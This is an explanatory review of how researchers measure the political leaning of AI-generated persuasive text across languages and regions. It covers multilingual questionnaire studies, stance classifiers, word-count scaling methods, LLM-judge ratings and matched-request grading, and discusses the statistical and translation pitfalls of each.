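# Political leaning of AI-generated persuasive content across languages and regions

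## What a political leaning is, and how a text comes to have one

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then continues or answers the text a person gives it. People use these models to write, in many languages, persuasive content such as opinion pieces, slanted news stories and campaign comments. Persuasive content aims to move readers toward a position, and its political leaning can vary with the language. A model may write a left-leaning article when asked in one language and a right-leaning one when asked for the same thing in another.

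Such a pair of articles could have several explanations. The model may hold something like different political views in different languages, the newspapers it was trained on may differ between the two languages, or whoever commissioned the articles may have wanted them to differ. "Left" and "right" may also mean different things in the two countries, in which case the articles may agree more than their labels do. Telling these explanations apart takes a few distinctions and some idea of how developers make a model.

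### Training and prompts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, describes two main stages in building a model. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model. A base model given the opening of an editorial will continue it with text that an editorial writer might plausibly have written.

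Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers, reward it for outputs that people rate highly, and penalise it for those they rate badly. The ratings matter for politics because somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer to a question about abortion or Taiwan.

The user then writes a request, or prompt, and the language of that request is the prompt language. Most people use a model through a product that includes other software. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window and web access, so an answer may draw on web pages the software has just fetched as well as on training. Whoever runs the product can also put standing instructions before every request, and readers of the resulting text normally never see them.

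### Stance, leaning and ideology

A stance is the position a text takes for or against one stated proposition, policy, person or country. An article arguing for a higher minimum wage has a stance on the minimum wage, but it may not take any other political position.

A political leaning is a pattern of stances across issues, placed on a stated scale. If a model writes fifty editorials on fifty subjects, and most of them favour positions such as higher taxes on the rich, looser immigration rules and easier access to abortion, its output leans left on the American scale. A single article seldom contains enough stances to show a leaning.

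Ideology is a stronger claim still. It means a connected set of political beliefs that an agent holds and uses to reach positions on new issues. In the classic treatment, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the American political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by "constraint". His practical test of constraint was how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. For example, a man who opposes the expansion of Social Security, the American public pension, is probably a conservative, and he probably also opposes nationalising industry and steeply progressive income taxes.

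Under Converse's second test, a change in one part of a real belief system forces an adjustment elsewhere. Suppose a voter likes a party and one of its policies, then learns that the party has turned against the policy. The voter must either like the party less or drop the policy, and whichever belief survives was the more central of the two.

Converse thought that a small number of thinkers put these packages of positions together and that everyone else learns which positions go together, often without learning why. He expected that a very large majority of Americans had picked up the idea that communists are atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the link. A language model trained on text in which the same positions keep appearing together could likewise reproduce the package, and its answers would then pass the prediction test. A measured leaning therefore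 does not show whether anything in the model connects one position to the next.

Self-description does not settle a text's political leaning either. Pan and Xu, in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, distinguish "operational" ideology, how a person's preferences are arranged, from "symbolic" ideology, the label the person uses. A statement in a model's output that the model is politically neutral is evidence only about the label.

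### Left and right in different countries

Political scientists have mostly stopped describing the views of whole populations with a single line from left to right. They usually use two dimensions instead, as Johnston and Ollerenshaw (2020) describe in *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* The economic dimension covers redistribution, regulation and social insurance, and the cultural one covers national boundaries and traditional morality. In the United States, at least among people who follow politics, those who want lower taxes and less regulation also tend to be cultural traditionalists. An American can easily come to think that "right-wing" means holding both sets of views.

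Eastern Europe is the standard counterexample. Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2006), in *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West*, used a 2002 survey in which 238 experts placed 171 European parties on both the economic and cultural dimensions. In Western Europe, 81 of 98 parties were either economically left and culturally liberal or economically right and culturally traditional. In the formerly communist countries, 50 of 73 parties were either economically left and culturally traditional or economically right and culturally liberal. Only five were both economically left and culturally liberal, the combination typical of the left in Western Europe.

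Marks and colleagues offer a historical explanation. Communist governments delivered more economic equality than market economies, but also suppressed dissent and alternative ways of living. People who wanted to break with that past therefore wanted both markets and civil liberties. Economic equality and traditional authority were defended by parties that represented those who lost out in the change, such as manual workers and older people in rural areas.

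Poland still has parties of this kind, although its radical right is now more mixed. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025), which reports the most recent round of the same survey, places two Polish parties in the radical right family because of their cultural positions. Law and Justice (PiS) leans left on economics, while Konfederacja combines extreme cultural conservatism with free-market economics. Western Europe has also grown more varied. France's Rassemblement National takes vaguely centre-left economic positions, while Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are on the economic right.

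A Polish article might defend the traditional family and call for more generous welfare payments, a combination that would not seem odd to a voter for the Law and Justice party (PiS). On a single American-style scale, however, the first position counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, so their average falls near the centre. Anyone who saw only the score would think the article was moderate, although it isn't moderate on either subject.

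Among the public, as among parties, cultural and economic conservatism do not usually go together as they do in the United States. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) compared six pairs of cultural and economic attitudes, using surveys of some 326,000 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. Depending on the pair, the two kinds of conservatism were positively correlated in 7 to 21 per cent of nations and negatively correlated in 34 to 58 per cent. Malka and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between people who want both cultural and economic protection and people who want freedom in both.

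I would not lean too hard on that reading.

The average correlations are tiny, between −0.01 and −0.06, and several of the attitudes were each measured with a single survey question, which pushes correlations toward zero. It is safer to conclude that in most publics these attitudes are not strongly correlated in either direction.

In China, the meanings of "left" and "right" are nearly reversed. The Diplomat (2015) describes the Chinese left as traditional and Maoist, with an emphasis on nationalism and a strong state, and the Chinese right as more open to free markets and Western values, including human rights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that a supporter of gay rights counts as a liberal on the left in the United States and as a liberal on the right in China. Translating a request for a "left-wing" article word for word into Chinese may therefore change which political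 views are being requested.

Even with the labels reversed, a single left-right scale describes people's views only loosely. Pan and Xu analysed a 50-question online survey that 460,532 people completed between 2012 and 2014. Respondents who preferred democratic institutions tended to favour markets and to be less nationalistic and less traditional. But the best single dimension accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in answers and correctly predicted about 70 per cent of them, considerably less than similar work finds in the United States. Because the respondents chose to take part, Pan and Xu reweighted the sample and checked their results on who holds which views against a nationally representative survey.

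### For or against the government

It is often more useful to ask whether a political text supports or criticises the government, especially where the state controls much of the press or the main political quarrel is over the regime itself. In *Electoral Cleavage Structure*, Korgunyuk studied Russia's 2021 parliamentary election and found divisions such as "authoritarianism–democracy" and "hawks–doves", which government elites had themselves started. A scale based on taxes and welfare would miss both.

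V-Dem, a research project that collects expert ratings of political institutions, already uses questions that could serve as models for such a scale. Its experts rate how many of a country's major print and broadcast outlets routinely criticise the government, from none to all of them doing so at least occasionally. They also rate the range of perspectives in the media, from only the government's to every perspective important in that society. These ratings cover whole media systems, but a reader can ask much the same about one article, such as whether it repeats the official account and whether it gives any room to the critics.

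This scale also has problems. It has to specify which government it refers to, because an article in Spanish may praise Beijing and attack Madrid. An article that defends a governing party also changes sides on the scale when that party loses an election, even if its text stays the same. And people can support some of a government's policies while opposing others. In Pan and Xu's data, people who wanted political reform tended to like the market reforms that the Chinese Communist Party was pursuing, while people content with the political system tended to dislike the economic policy. An article that is pro-government on one of these subjects could be critical on the other.

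### Three meanings of "across languages and regions"

The language of a prompt, the language of the article it produces, the country the article is about, and the country its readers live in can all differ. For example, someone might write a prompt in English asking for an Arabic article about French pension reform for readers in Morocco.

In everyday use, the prompt language, the country being discussed and the intended audience change together, which makes them easy to confuse. A Polish speaker will typically ask in Polish, about Poland, for Polish readers, so comparing that person's results with an American's compares countries and audiences as well as languages. Even a carefully translated question can change meaning. "Should the government cut taxes?" most naturally refers to the Polish government when asked in Polish, and to the American or British government when asked in English.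 A model that answers the two versions differently is not necessarily being inconsistent, because it has in effect answered two questions. To isolate the effect of the prompt language, an experimenter has to name the country and the intended reader, and then change only the language.

A language does not identify a single region. Spanish has readers in Madrid, Mexico City and Miami, who have different governments to support or oppose.

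The audience affects a text's leaning most when someone is targeting that audience. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion that hides who is behind it. The operator is the person or organisation that directs the effort and instructs the model, and the client is whoever pays the operator, if anyone does. An operator may want different politics for different readers, as with the commercial network that wrote content with opposite slants for different countries. The variation then reflects the operator's plan, and the model might have written something else without those instructions.

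### Where an apparent leaning can come from

Several causes can act on one text, and they can cancel as well as add up. A text that scores as neutral may be the product of a slanted instruction working against a model's usual tendency the other way. The main candidates are these:

- Pretraining text can tilt a model if most of what it learned from in a given language came from one political side.
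- Post-training can move answers toward a position, or toward declining to take one, through the examples that developers choose and the answers that raters prefer.
- The wording and language of the request can set the direction, since a question about "illegal immigrants" invites a different article from one about "undocumented migrants", and a change of language may bring in a different country's assumptions.
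- Source material that a user supplies, or that the software retrieves from the web, can pass its own slant into the text.
- An operator's instruction can fix the position in advance, whatever the model would have written without it.
- Translation can strengthen, soften or reverse a stance when a political term has no close equivalent in the other language.
- Error in the measuring tool, which may be a fixed questionnaire or a second language model that labels the text (an LLM judge), can create a leaning on paper that readers in the country concerned would not recognise.

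## Measuring leaning with questionnaires in many languages

Researchers commonly measure a model's political leaning by giving it a questionnaire written for people. This method is appealing for comparing languages because the statements are fixed, translations often already exist, and answers in every language are scored on the same scale. Explaining why a model's score changes with the language is harder.

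### From a statement to a score

The usual questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public quiz that has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, including "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent answers "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

To test a model, a researcher sends it each statement, preceded by a question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition?") and followed by the four options and usually an instruction to pick one. A program reads the choice and looks up its point value. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (*Same Model, Different Politics?*, 2026) add up the points for the economic statements, divide by 8 and add 0.38. For the social statements, they divide by 19.5 and add 2.41. The economic axis runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and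 the social axis from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

The test's makers do not publish the points, so researchers have had to work them out from the scores the website returns. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 randomly completed tests, fitted a formula to most of the results and predicted the rest almost exactly. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while doing so on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47. If a model changes its answers to three or four economic statements, its economic score can therefore shift a few points to the left or right.

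Voting-advice tests avoid the axes. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes one, the Wahl-O-Mat, before major elections. The version for the 2025 federal election has 38 statements, and users can agree, disagree or stay neutral. The program compares their answers with the parties' official positions and gives a percentage match with each party. Nobody has to define "left", because the parties are the reference points, but the result means little outside Germany.

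Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 statements to ChatGPT (the old GPT-3.5 model) and DeepSeek in German and English, and to Grok in English only, asking each one 100 times. ChatGPT's answers matched every party's more often in German than in English. Its match with the Greens rose from 58 to 84 per cent of statements, and its match with the far-right AfD rose from 11 to 26 per cent. The rise for the Greens is therefore not enough on its own to show that ChatGPT leans more towards them in German.

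ChatGPT moved closer to both the Greens and the AfD in German, so the change wasn't a shift to the left or the right. Kurtulus and Kruspe counted only identical answers as matches, and the models chose "neutral" more often than the parties did. ChatGPT most likely chose "neutral" less often in German, which would bring it closer to every party.

### Fourteen languages, seven models

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed multilingual use of the Political Compass in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They tested seven open models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families. They used the test's official versions in 14 languages and asked for each answer with 11 differently worded prompts, giving each model 11 scores per language on each axis.

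Larger models scored further toward the libertarian left, and this lean was usually among the strongest in English. In Turkish, however, the smaller Aya model scored as authoritarian right, and the larger one scored closer to the centre but still not on the left, where the other languages were. Slovenian, Polish and Persian also departed from the pattern in some models.

For each of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether the two sets of 11 scores differed by more than chance would explain. They used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

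| Model | Pairs that differ on the economic axis (of 91) | Pairs that differ on the social axis (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 31 | 49 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 33 | 43 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 36 | 28 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 44 | 53 |

The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more finely differentiated political representations for each language. But the counts could also rise because larger models give steadier answers. A model's 11 scores in each language would then be closer together, and a smaller gap between two languages would be enough to pass the test.

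Translation is a bigger problem for reading these counts as facts about the models. The 11 paraphrases changed only the question around each statement ("What is your view on…", "Give your verdict on…"). If the official Turkish translation makes a statement sound milder than the English one does, that difference affects all 11 Turkish scores and looks like a stable political difference. The statistics show that the Turkish and English questionnaires produce different scores, but not how much of the gap comes from the translation.

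### Do the models move together?

One way to check whether translation affects the results is to give several models the same pair of questionnaires. If the Spanish wording alone pushed answers to the right, every model should give more right-leaning answers in Spanish.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran this comparison with three generations of OpenAI models and recent Qwen and Mistral models. Each model completed the official English and Spanish tests three times under each of six personas, five drawn from Argentine politics and one neutral. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right in Spanish than in English (95 per cent confidence interval 0.57 to 1.51), and GPT-4o scored 0.28 points further left. On the social axis, GPT-5.2 was 0.58 points more libertarian in Spanish and Qwen was 0.38 points more authoritarian. Mistral showed no detectable shift on either axis.

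So a uniform tilt in the Spanish text cannot be the whole explanation. Translation may still matter, since two models can react differently to the same odd phrase. Levy Yeyati and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate the two causes. Their averages also combine the neutral persona with the Argentine ones, so they don't describe what an ordinary user would see.

The shifts were large enough to change how the models ranked. In English, GPT-3.5 scored further left on economics than GPT-4o (−2.77 against −1.86), but in Spanish the order reversed (−1.72 against −2.15). Every model's average score still fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the map in both languages.

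In *Navigating the political compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) covered far more countries. They gave the test to 15 widely used multilingual models in the official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries, and also assigned the models nationalities. Varying both language and nationality helps separate the effect of writing in a country's language from that of telling the model to answer as a citizen of that country. They found that language strongly influenced the measured ideology, and that smaller models were more stable when the prompt varied.

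That stability may not be a virtue, because a model whose answers don't depend on the statements will get much the same score in every language. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma and Qwen models, and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre of the map whatever persona they assigned to it. Exactly half of its individual answers leaned each way, as random answering would produce.

### Steering in English, measuring in Turkish

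Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to change a model's score by altering its internal calculations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a thousand internal components called attention heads. To find which heads' outputs distinguished liberal from conservative text, they first fed the model 1,280 texts of each kind and trained a simple classifier on each head's output. The best classifier was right 90 per cent of the time.

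For each of the 256 most informative heads, they then calculated a direction, which was the difference between the head's average output on liberal texts and its average output on conservative texts. While the model answered the Political Compass, they added a multiple of that direction to the head's output. This moved the English scores toward the chosen side under all 11 paraphrases.

The directions came from English texts, yet they also moved the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the model handles political content in partly the same way across languages, and it counts against the idea that the model stores a separate political outlook for each one. It doesn't explain the gaps between languages in the unsteered model. At the strength used for the main English result, steering toward the liberal side also raised the average number of unusable Turkish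 answers from 0.6 to 32.8.

### Counting the leanings in 32 languages

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model write two or three sentences of opinion on each of the 62 statements in the language being tested, instead of choosing an answer. A classifier then labelled each reply with one of the four standard answers and gave a confidence score. Strong agreement counted as +10, agreement as +5, disagreement as −5 and strong disagreement as −10, each multiplied by the classifier's confidence. They averaged the results over the 62 statements to get the model's mean stance in that language. They read negative averages as left or libertarian and positive ones as right or authoritarian.

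They published results for 32 languages, with 95 per cent intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the 62 scores. The table below shows ten of these languages. The last column gives the results after a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, estimated from the width of the published intervals.

| Language | Mean stance | 95% interval | Includes zero? | Distinct from zero after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
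| Portuguese | −2.49 | −3.35 to −1.59 | No | Yes |
| Persian | −2.17 | −3.00 to −1.30 | No | Yes |
| Polish | −1.31 | −2.20 to −0.36 | No | No |
| English | −1.10 | −2.07 to −0.04 | No | No |
| German | −0.71 | −1.58 to 0.16 | Yes | No |
| Chinese | −0.55 | −1.55 to 0.44 | Yes | No |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.97 to 0.86 | Yes | No |
| Amharic | +1.18 | 0.12 to 2.22 | No | No |
| Thai | +1.36 | 0.52 to 2.17 | No | Borderline |
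| Zulu | +2.62 | 1.88 to 3.32 | No | Yes |

Of the 32 intervals, 18 include zero, so the data for more than half of the languages are compatible with no leaning. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Nadeem and colleagues that political bias is present across all languages, although they acknowledge that many of the intervals overlap zero. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove neutrality. The German interval, for example, is also compatible with a mean of −1.5, which would be a stronger lean than the English estimate.

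Some of the 14 apparent leanings may also be due to chance, because a 95 per cent interval misses the true value about one time in 20. If the model had no leaning in any of the 32 languages, an average of 1.6 intervals would still exclude zero, and the chance of at least one false leaning would be about 80 per cent if the languages were independent.

Fourteen is far more than 1.6, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern, but it could easily explain some of the weaker cases. The correction makes each interval about 60 per cent wider. The intervals then run from roughly −2.7 to +0.5 for English and from −0.5 to +2.9 for Amharic, so neither language's result still counts as a leaning. Six languages still clearly show a leaning (Portuguese, Persian, Northern Sotho, Tsonga, Xhosa and Zulu), and Arabic and Thai are borderline.

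Four of those six are southern African languages, and all four have positive scores. These scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek is right-wing in, say, Zulu, because the scoring formula, as Nadeem and colleagues give it, adds points for agreeing and subtracts them for disagreeing, whatever the statement says. A model that tends to agree with any statement in a language it knows poorly would get a positive score even if it had no political leaning. The score also averages the economic and social axes, so a model that was economically left and socially authoritarian could score near zero, much like the Polish article that defends both welfare payments and the traditional family.

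The same doubt applies to their proposed remedy, which aligns the model's internal representations of each language with English, then steers them all toward a neutral point. After steering, the Zulu mean shrank to 0.90 and the Portuguese mean to −0.78, and 25 of the 32 intervals included zero. But scores would also shrink if the steered model just wrote more lukewarm sentences.

### Why the scores are fragile

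Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the first full case against using questionnaires to measure the political leaning of language models. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass test to a language model. Ten forced the model to choose one of the four options, and none had properly established that its results would hold if the prompt were reworded.

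Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the options without telling them to pick one. The most compliant model gave a usable answer to only 76 per cent of the statements, and four models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed in 95 that it could not express an opinion and presented arguments for both sides in 63. The test has no option for either response. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful prompts, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models complied more, others complied less, and the two GPT-4 versions hardly changed.

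They object that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves. This seems right for ordinary conversations. The objection is weaker when the concern is people telling a model to take a side, since much persuasive writing is produced that way.

Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. Asking the Mistral model how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis. For both models tested this way, the largest gap between paraphrases exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Even so, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter throughout.

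The last experiment asked the models for a blog post or opinion piece with a clear stance instead of a multiple-choice answer. On roughly a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed when writing, and no statement changed in the other direction. This suggests that the answer format itself encourages agreement or disagreement, which complicates any score based on them. It is also a reason not to use a questionnaire to predict leaning in free text.

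Debevc and colleagues found the same kinds of fragility in the more recent Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, as well as new ones, including sensitivity to the order of the answer options. A model that always picked the first option would score zero on the economic axis but about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis, because agreement counts toward one end of the social axis for 31 statements and toward the other for only 12.

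Models give refusals and other unusable answers more often in some languages than in others. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable answer 0.5 per cent of the time in English, 27 per cent in Spanish and 29 per cent in Russian. If a model mainly skips the most sensitive statements, its Russian score is based on fewer and less sensitive statements than its English score.

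Adapting a questionnaire to local politics can make results harder to compare across languages. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) had native speakers translate the statements into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi and adapt them to Pakistani debates. GPT models scored as libertarian left in English and authoritarian left in the Pakistani languages. But the English test used the original, unadapted statements, so the content changed along with the language. Literal translations would have kept the content the same, but they might have covered disputes that Pakistani readers don't have.

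The map has no neutral centre, either. The test's statements and weights date from 2001 and do not appear to have changed much since. The zero point is not the average opinion of any public, and a position considered moderate in Warsaw may not be in Lahore. Neither axis records whether an answer supports or criticises the government.

### What averaging repairs

Researchers who use the Political Compass can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed options cannot capture the richness of an open answer, but defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It cites David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on several questionnaires. Flaws peculiar to one questionnaire are unlikely to explain that agreement.

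The other reply is to stop relying on a single run. For each model, persona and level of numerical precision, Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, option order, answer labels and other prompt features, and presented all 62 statements under each. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the four options, rather than a single choice. They also reversed the order of the options and of their labels in a balanced way, so that a preference for the first option, or for the letter A, cancels out.

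Averaging across phrasings removes most of the effect of choosing one particular phrasing, and the spread across phrasings shows how far to trust the average. The larger models still leaned libertarian left after these steps, so it is hard to dismiss their lean as an artefact of formatting.

However, because the balanced design makes every habit based on position or labels average to zero, a model that ignores the statements scores at the centre, as a moderate would. Debevc and colleagues therefore also checked the individual answers. When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B moved toward the middle, but mostly by replacing "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" with milder answers. The share of its economic answers at the extremes fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share that were left-leaning fell only from 71 to 64 per cent.

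Averaging, even over 300 prompts, does not remove errors that every run shares, such as a skewed translation or an idea of the political centre that dates from 2001. Reversing the order of the options does not correct for a model that agrees with every statement, because the model will choose "agree" wherever it appears. A confidence interval covers only the variation that researchers sampled, such as different prompts or statements, and not whatever they held fixed. The answer format is usually held fixed, but it can affect scores a lot. In a small English-only comparison, letting Qwen reason and write before choosing changed its scores by −1.9 points on the economic axis and −1.5 on the social axis.

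Gurgurov and colleagues regard the remaining differences between languages as real ideological variation, but Debevc and colleagues disagree. They found that changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but that a model told to be a left-libertarian still scored closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language. They conclude that the models understand political positions the same way across languages, and that translation and language-specific word probabilities shift the scores slightly. Their evidence is good for the first claim but weaker for the second, since a model could understand "left-libertarian" identically in Turkish and English and still have a different default position in each.

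For a single comparison between two languages, the size of the gap is probably the best guide to whether it is worth explaining. Changing the instructions can by itself produce a gap of half a point on a 20-point scale. If a gap of several points appears under many phrasings, it is worth explaining, and the first step is to have bilingual readers compare the two sets of statements.

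## Classifying the stance of written text across languages

A model's multiple-choice answers can disagree with what it writes, so to measure the leaning of its articles and comments, a person or program must read each text and decide which side it takes. If the classifications are less accurate in Polish than in English, the Polish and English texts can seem to differ politically when they don't. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about questionnaires.

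### Human coders

The oldest method is to have people classify texts by following a set of instructions. In 2018, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published an experiment in which ten coders read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) reports that the coders marked each statement as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. The instructions gave a demand to open the labour market to foreign workers as an example of a positive statement and a demand for restrictive asylum laws as an example of a negative one.

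Simply counting how often coders agree is misleading, because two people who mark nearly everything neutral will agree often by accident. The usual remedy is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders disagree on 20 per cent of texts and would disagree on 50 per cent if their labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, an earlier version of their paper, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) treat an alpha above 0.8 as satisfactory and one below 0.67 as poor.

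Individual readers agree only moderately about the political position of a text. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, had 597 Americans each place 30 tweets by members of Congress on a slider from extremely left to extremely right. The ratings of two randomly chosen people correlated at about 0.55, and at only about 0.2 when all the tweets came from Democrats. Averages were much more consistent. When the researchers split the roughly 20 ratings of each tweet into two halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.92, after a standard adjustment for the smaller groups. One coder per language is therefore a weak basis for comparing languages, even if the coder is careful.

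Human coding also depends on local knowledge. One Austrian statement proposed an annual assessment of how many immigrants the country needs and with what qualifications. The human coders read it as negative, while language models labelled it neutral. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that people who knew Austrian politics recognised a theme of anti-immigration rhetoric. A coder in another country, working from a translation, might well have labelled it neutral too.

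### Trained classifiers

People cannot read millions of articles, so researchers train stance classifiers on passages that people have labelled. A classifier takes a passage and a target, such as "vaccines", and returns "pro", "against" or "neutral". In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) applied one to articles from about 4,000 news sites. They split the articles into passages of up to 100 words, grouped the passages into stories, and used the most distinctive nouns in each story as targets. The classifier then labelled 96.3 million passage-target pairs.

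Researchers usually report a classifier's quality as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of texts that should have been flagged and were). Hanley and colleagues' classifier scored 0.85 on a test set of news text and 0.78 on topics absent from its training data.

However, F1 doesn't show whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts a stance. A classifier with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision has the same F1 as one with 60 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision, but the first overcounts "pro" texts by half and the second undercounts them by a third. The totals for two languages may therefore not be comparable even if the F1 scores are equal.

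Choosing the target also causes problems. In Hanley and colleagues' results, "Zelensky", "Zelenskyy" and "Zelenskiy" appear as three separate targets, each with its own weight in predicting a site's attitude to Ukraine. Other languages add their own spellings, scripts and case endings. A Polish article, for example, may have "Zełenski" in one sentence and "Zełenskiego" in the next. A search for one form will therefore find a larger share of the relevant passages in some languages than in others. A bare noun can also be ambiguous. Hanley and colleagues found that sites opposed to vaccines tended to be "against COVID", which could mean hostility to the disease, to the official measures or to the whole subject.

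### Counting words

In 2003, Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced Wordscores, a method that places texts on a scale using only word frequencies. The researcher starts with reference texts with known positions, say a left-wing manifesto at −1 and a right-wing one at +1. If "solidarity" makes up 6 of every 1,000 words in the left-wing manifesto and 2 of every 1,000 in the right-wing one, an occurrence of the word has a 75 per cent probability of coming from the left-wing manifesto. Its score is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1), or −0.5. A new text's position is the average score of the words it shares with the reference texts, counting repeats.

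Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in text *i* is

exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ)

Here ω is the text's position on the scale, α accounts for the text's length, ψ for how common the word is, and β for how sharply the word separates one end of the scale from the other. The program searches for the values that best fit all the word counts at once, and the researcher must then work out what the scale means. If half the articles are about farming and half are about banks, the scale may separate the articles by topic.

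Neither method can compare languages directly. Hungarian and Portuguese articles share almost no words, so the researcher has to run the program separately on each set, and each run produces its own scale. Wordfish normally sets the average text in a run to zero, so both sets would average zero even if every Hungarian article were to the right of every Portuguese one.

With Wordscores, a researcher could choose reference texts in both languages and place them on a common scale. But words that every text uses, such as "and", get scores near the middle and pull the scores of all new texts towards it, and the strength of this effect varies with the language's grammar and vocabulary. Translating everything into English first gives the texts a shared vocabulary, but the scores then reflect the translator's word choices as well as the writer's.

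### Asking a model for a position

Language models can process text in many languages, so a researcher can prompt one to rate a text's political position. In Le Mens and Gallego's procedure, the prompt describes a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and the model returns a number, or "NA" if the text has no political content. For a long document, a program submits each sentence separately and averages the numbers, excluding the NAs.

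Le Mens and Gallego found that the best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with expert coding of 18 British manifestos, with the voting records of US senators (using 100 tweets from each), and with the public's ratings of tweets. Scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human ratings. They also tested 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate on state subsidies. The models received each sentence in the original language, with instructions in English, and the best models again came close to the human benchmark.

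This is good evidence that recent models can put political texts in roughly the right order, but a high correlation does not rule out errors that matter for comparing languages. If a model scored every Greek text ten points too far right, its correlation with human coders on those texts would not change. Texts from two opposed parties are also an easy test. GPT-4o mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85 across all the tweets, but at 0.66 and 0.58 within the two parties. Le Mens and Gallego warn that differences in accuracy between languages can bias later analysis.

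Scoring one sentence at a time also gives a distorted result for an article that quotes an opponent to rebut him, because the quoted sentences shift the average toward the opponent's position. Submitting the whole text at once keeps the context, but it gave less accurate results on social policy for the British manifestos and made little difference for the senators' tweets.

Agreement is lower on harder texts. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three LLM judges rated 100 model responses from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) on the American spectrum. The average human and judge ratings correlated at 0.63. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the judges disagreed most with each other, so the correlation is probably lower than it would be for typical responses. Still, it accounts for only about 40 per cent of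 the variation in the human ratings, which is enough to show a trend across many texts but too little to classify any single text with confidence.

### Grading matched requests

Even-handedness grading measures whether a model helps both sides equally, whereas the methods above measure one text at a time. The researcher writes two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Write an essay arguing that the country should admit more immigrants" and the same request with "fewer" in place of "more". The model answers each in a separate conversation. A grader, usually an LLM with written criteria, compares the replies on features such as refusals, depth of argument and number of caveats. It marks the pair as symmetric or records which side got better help. The result is the share of pairs that are asymmetric and which side they favor.

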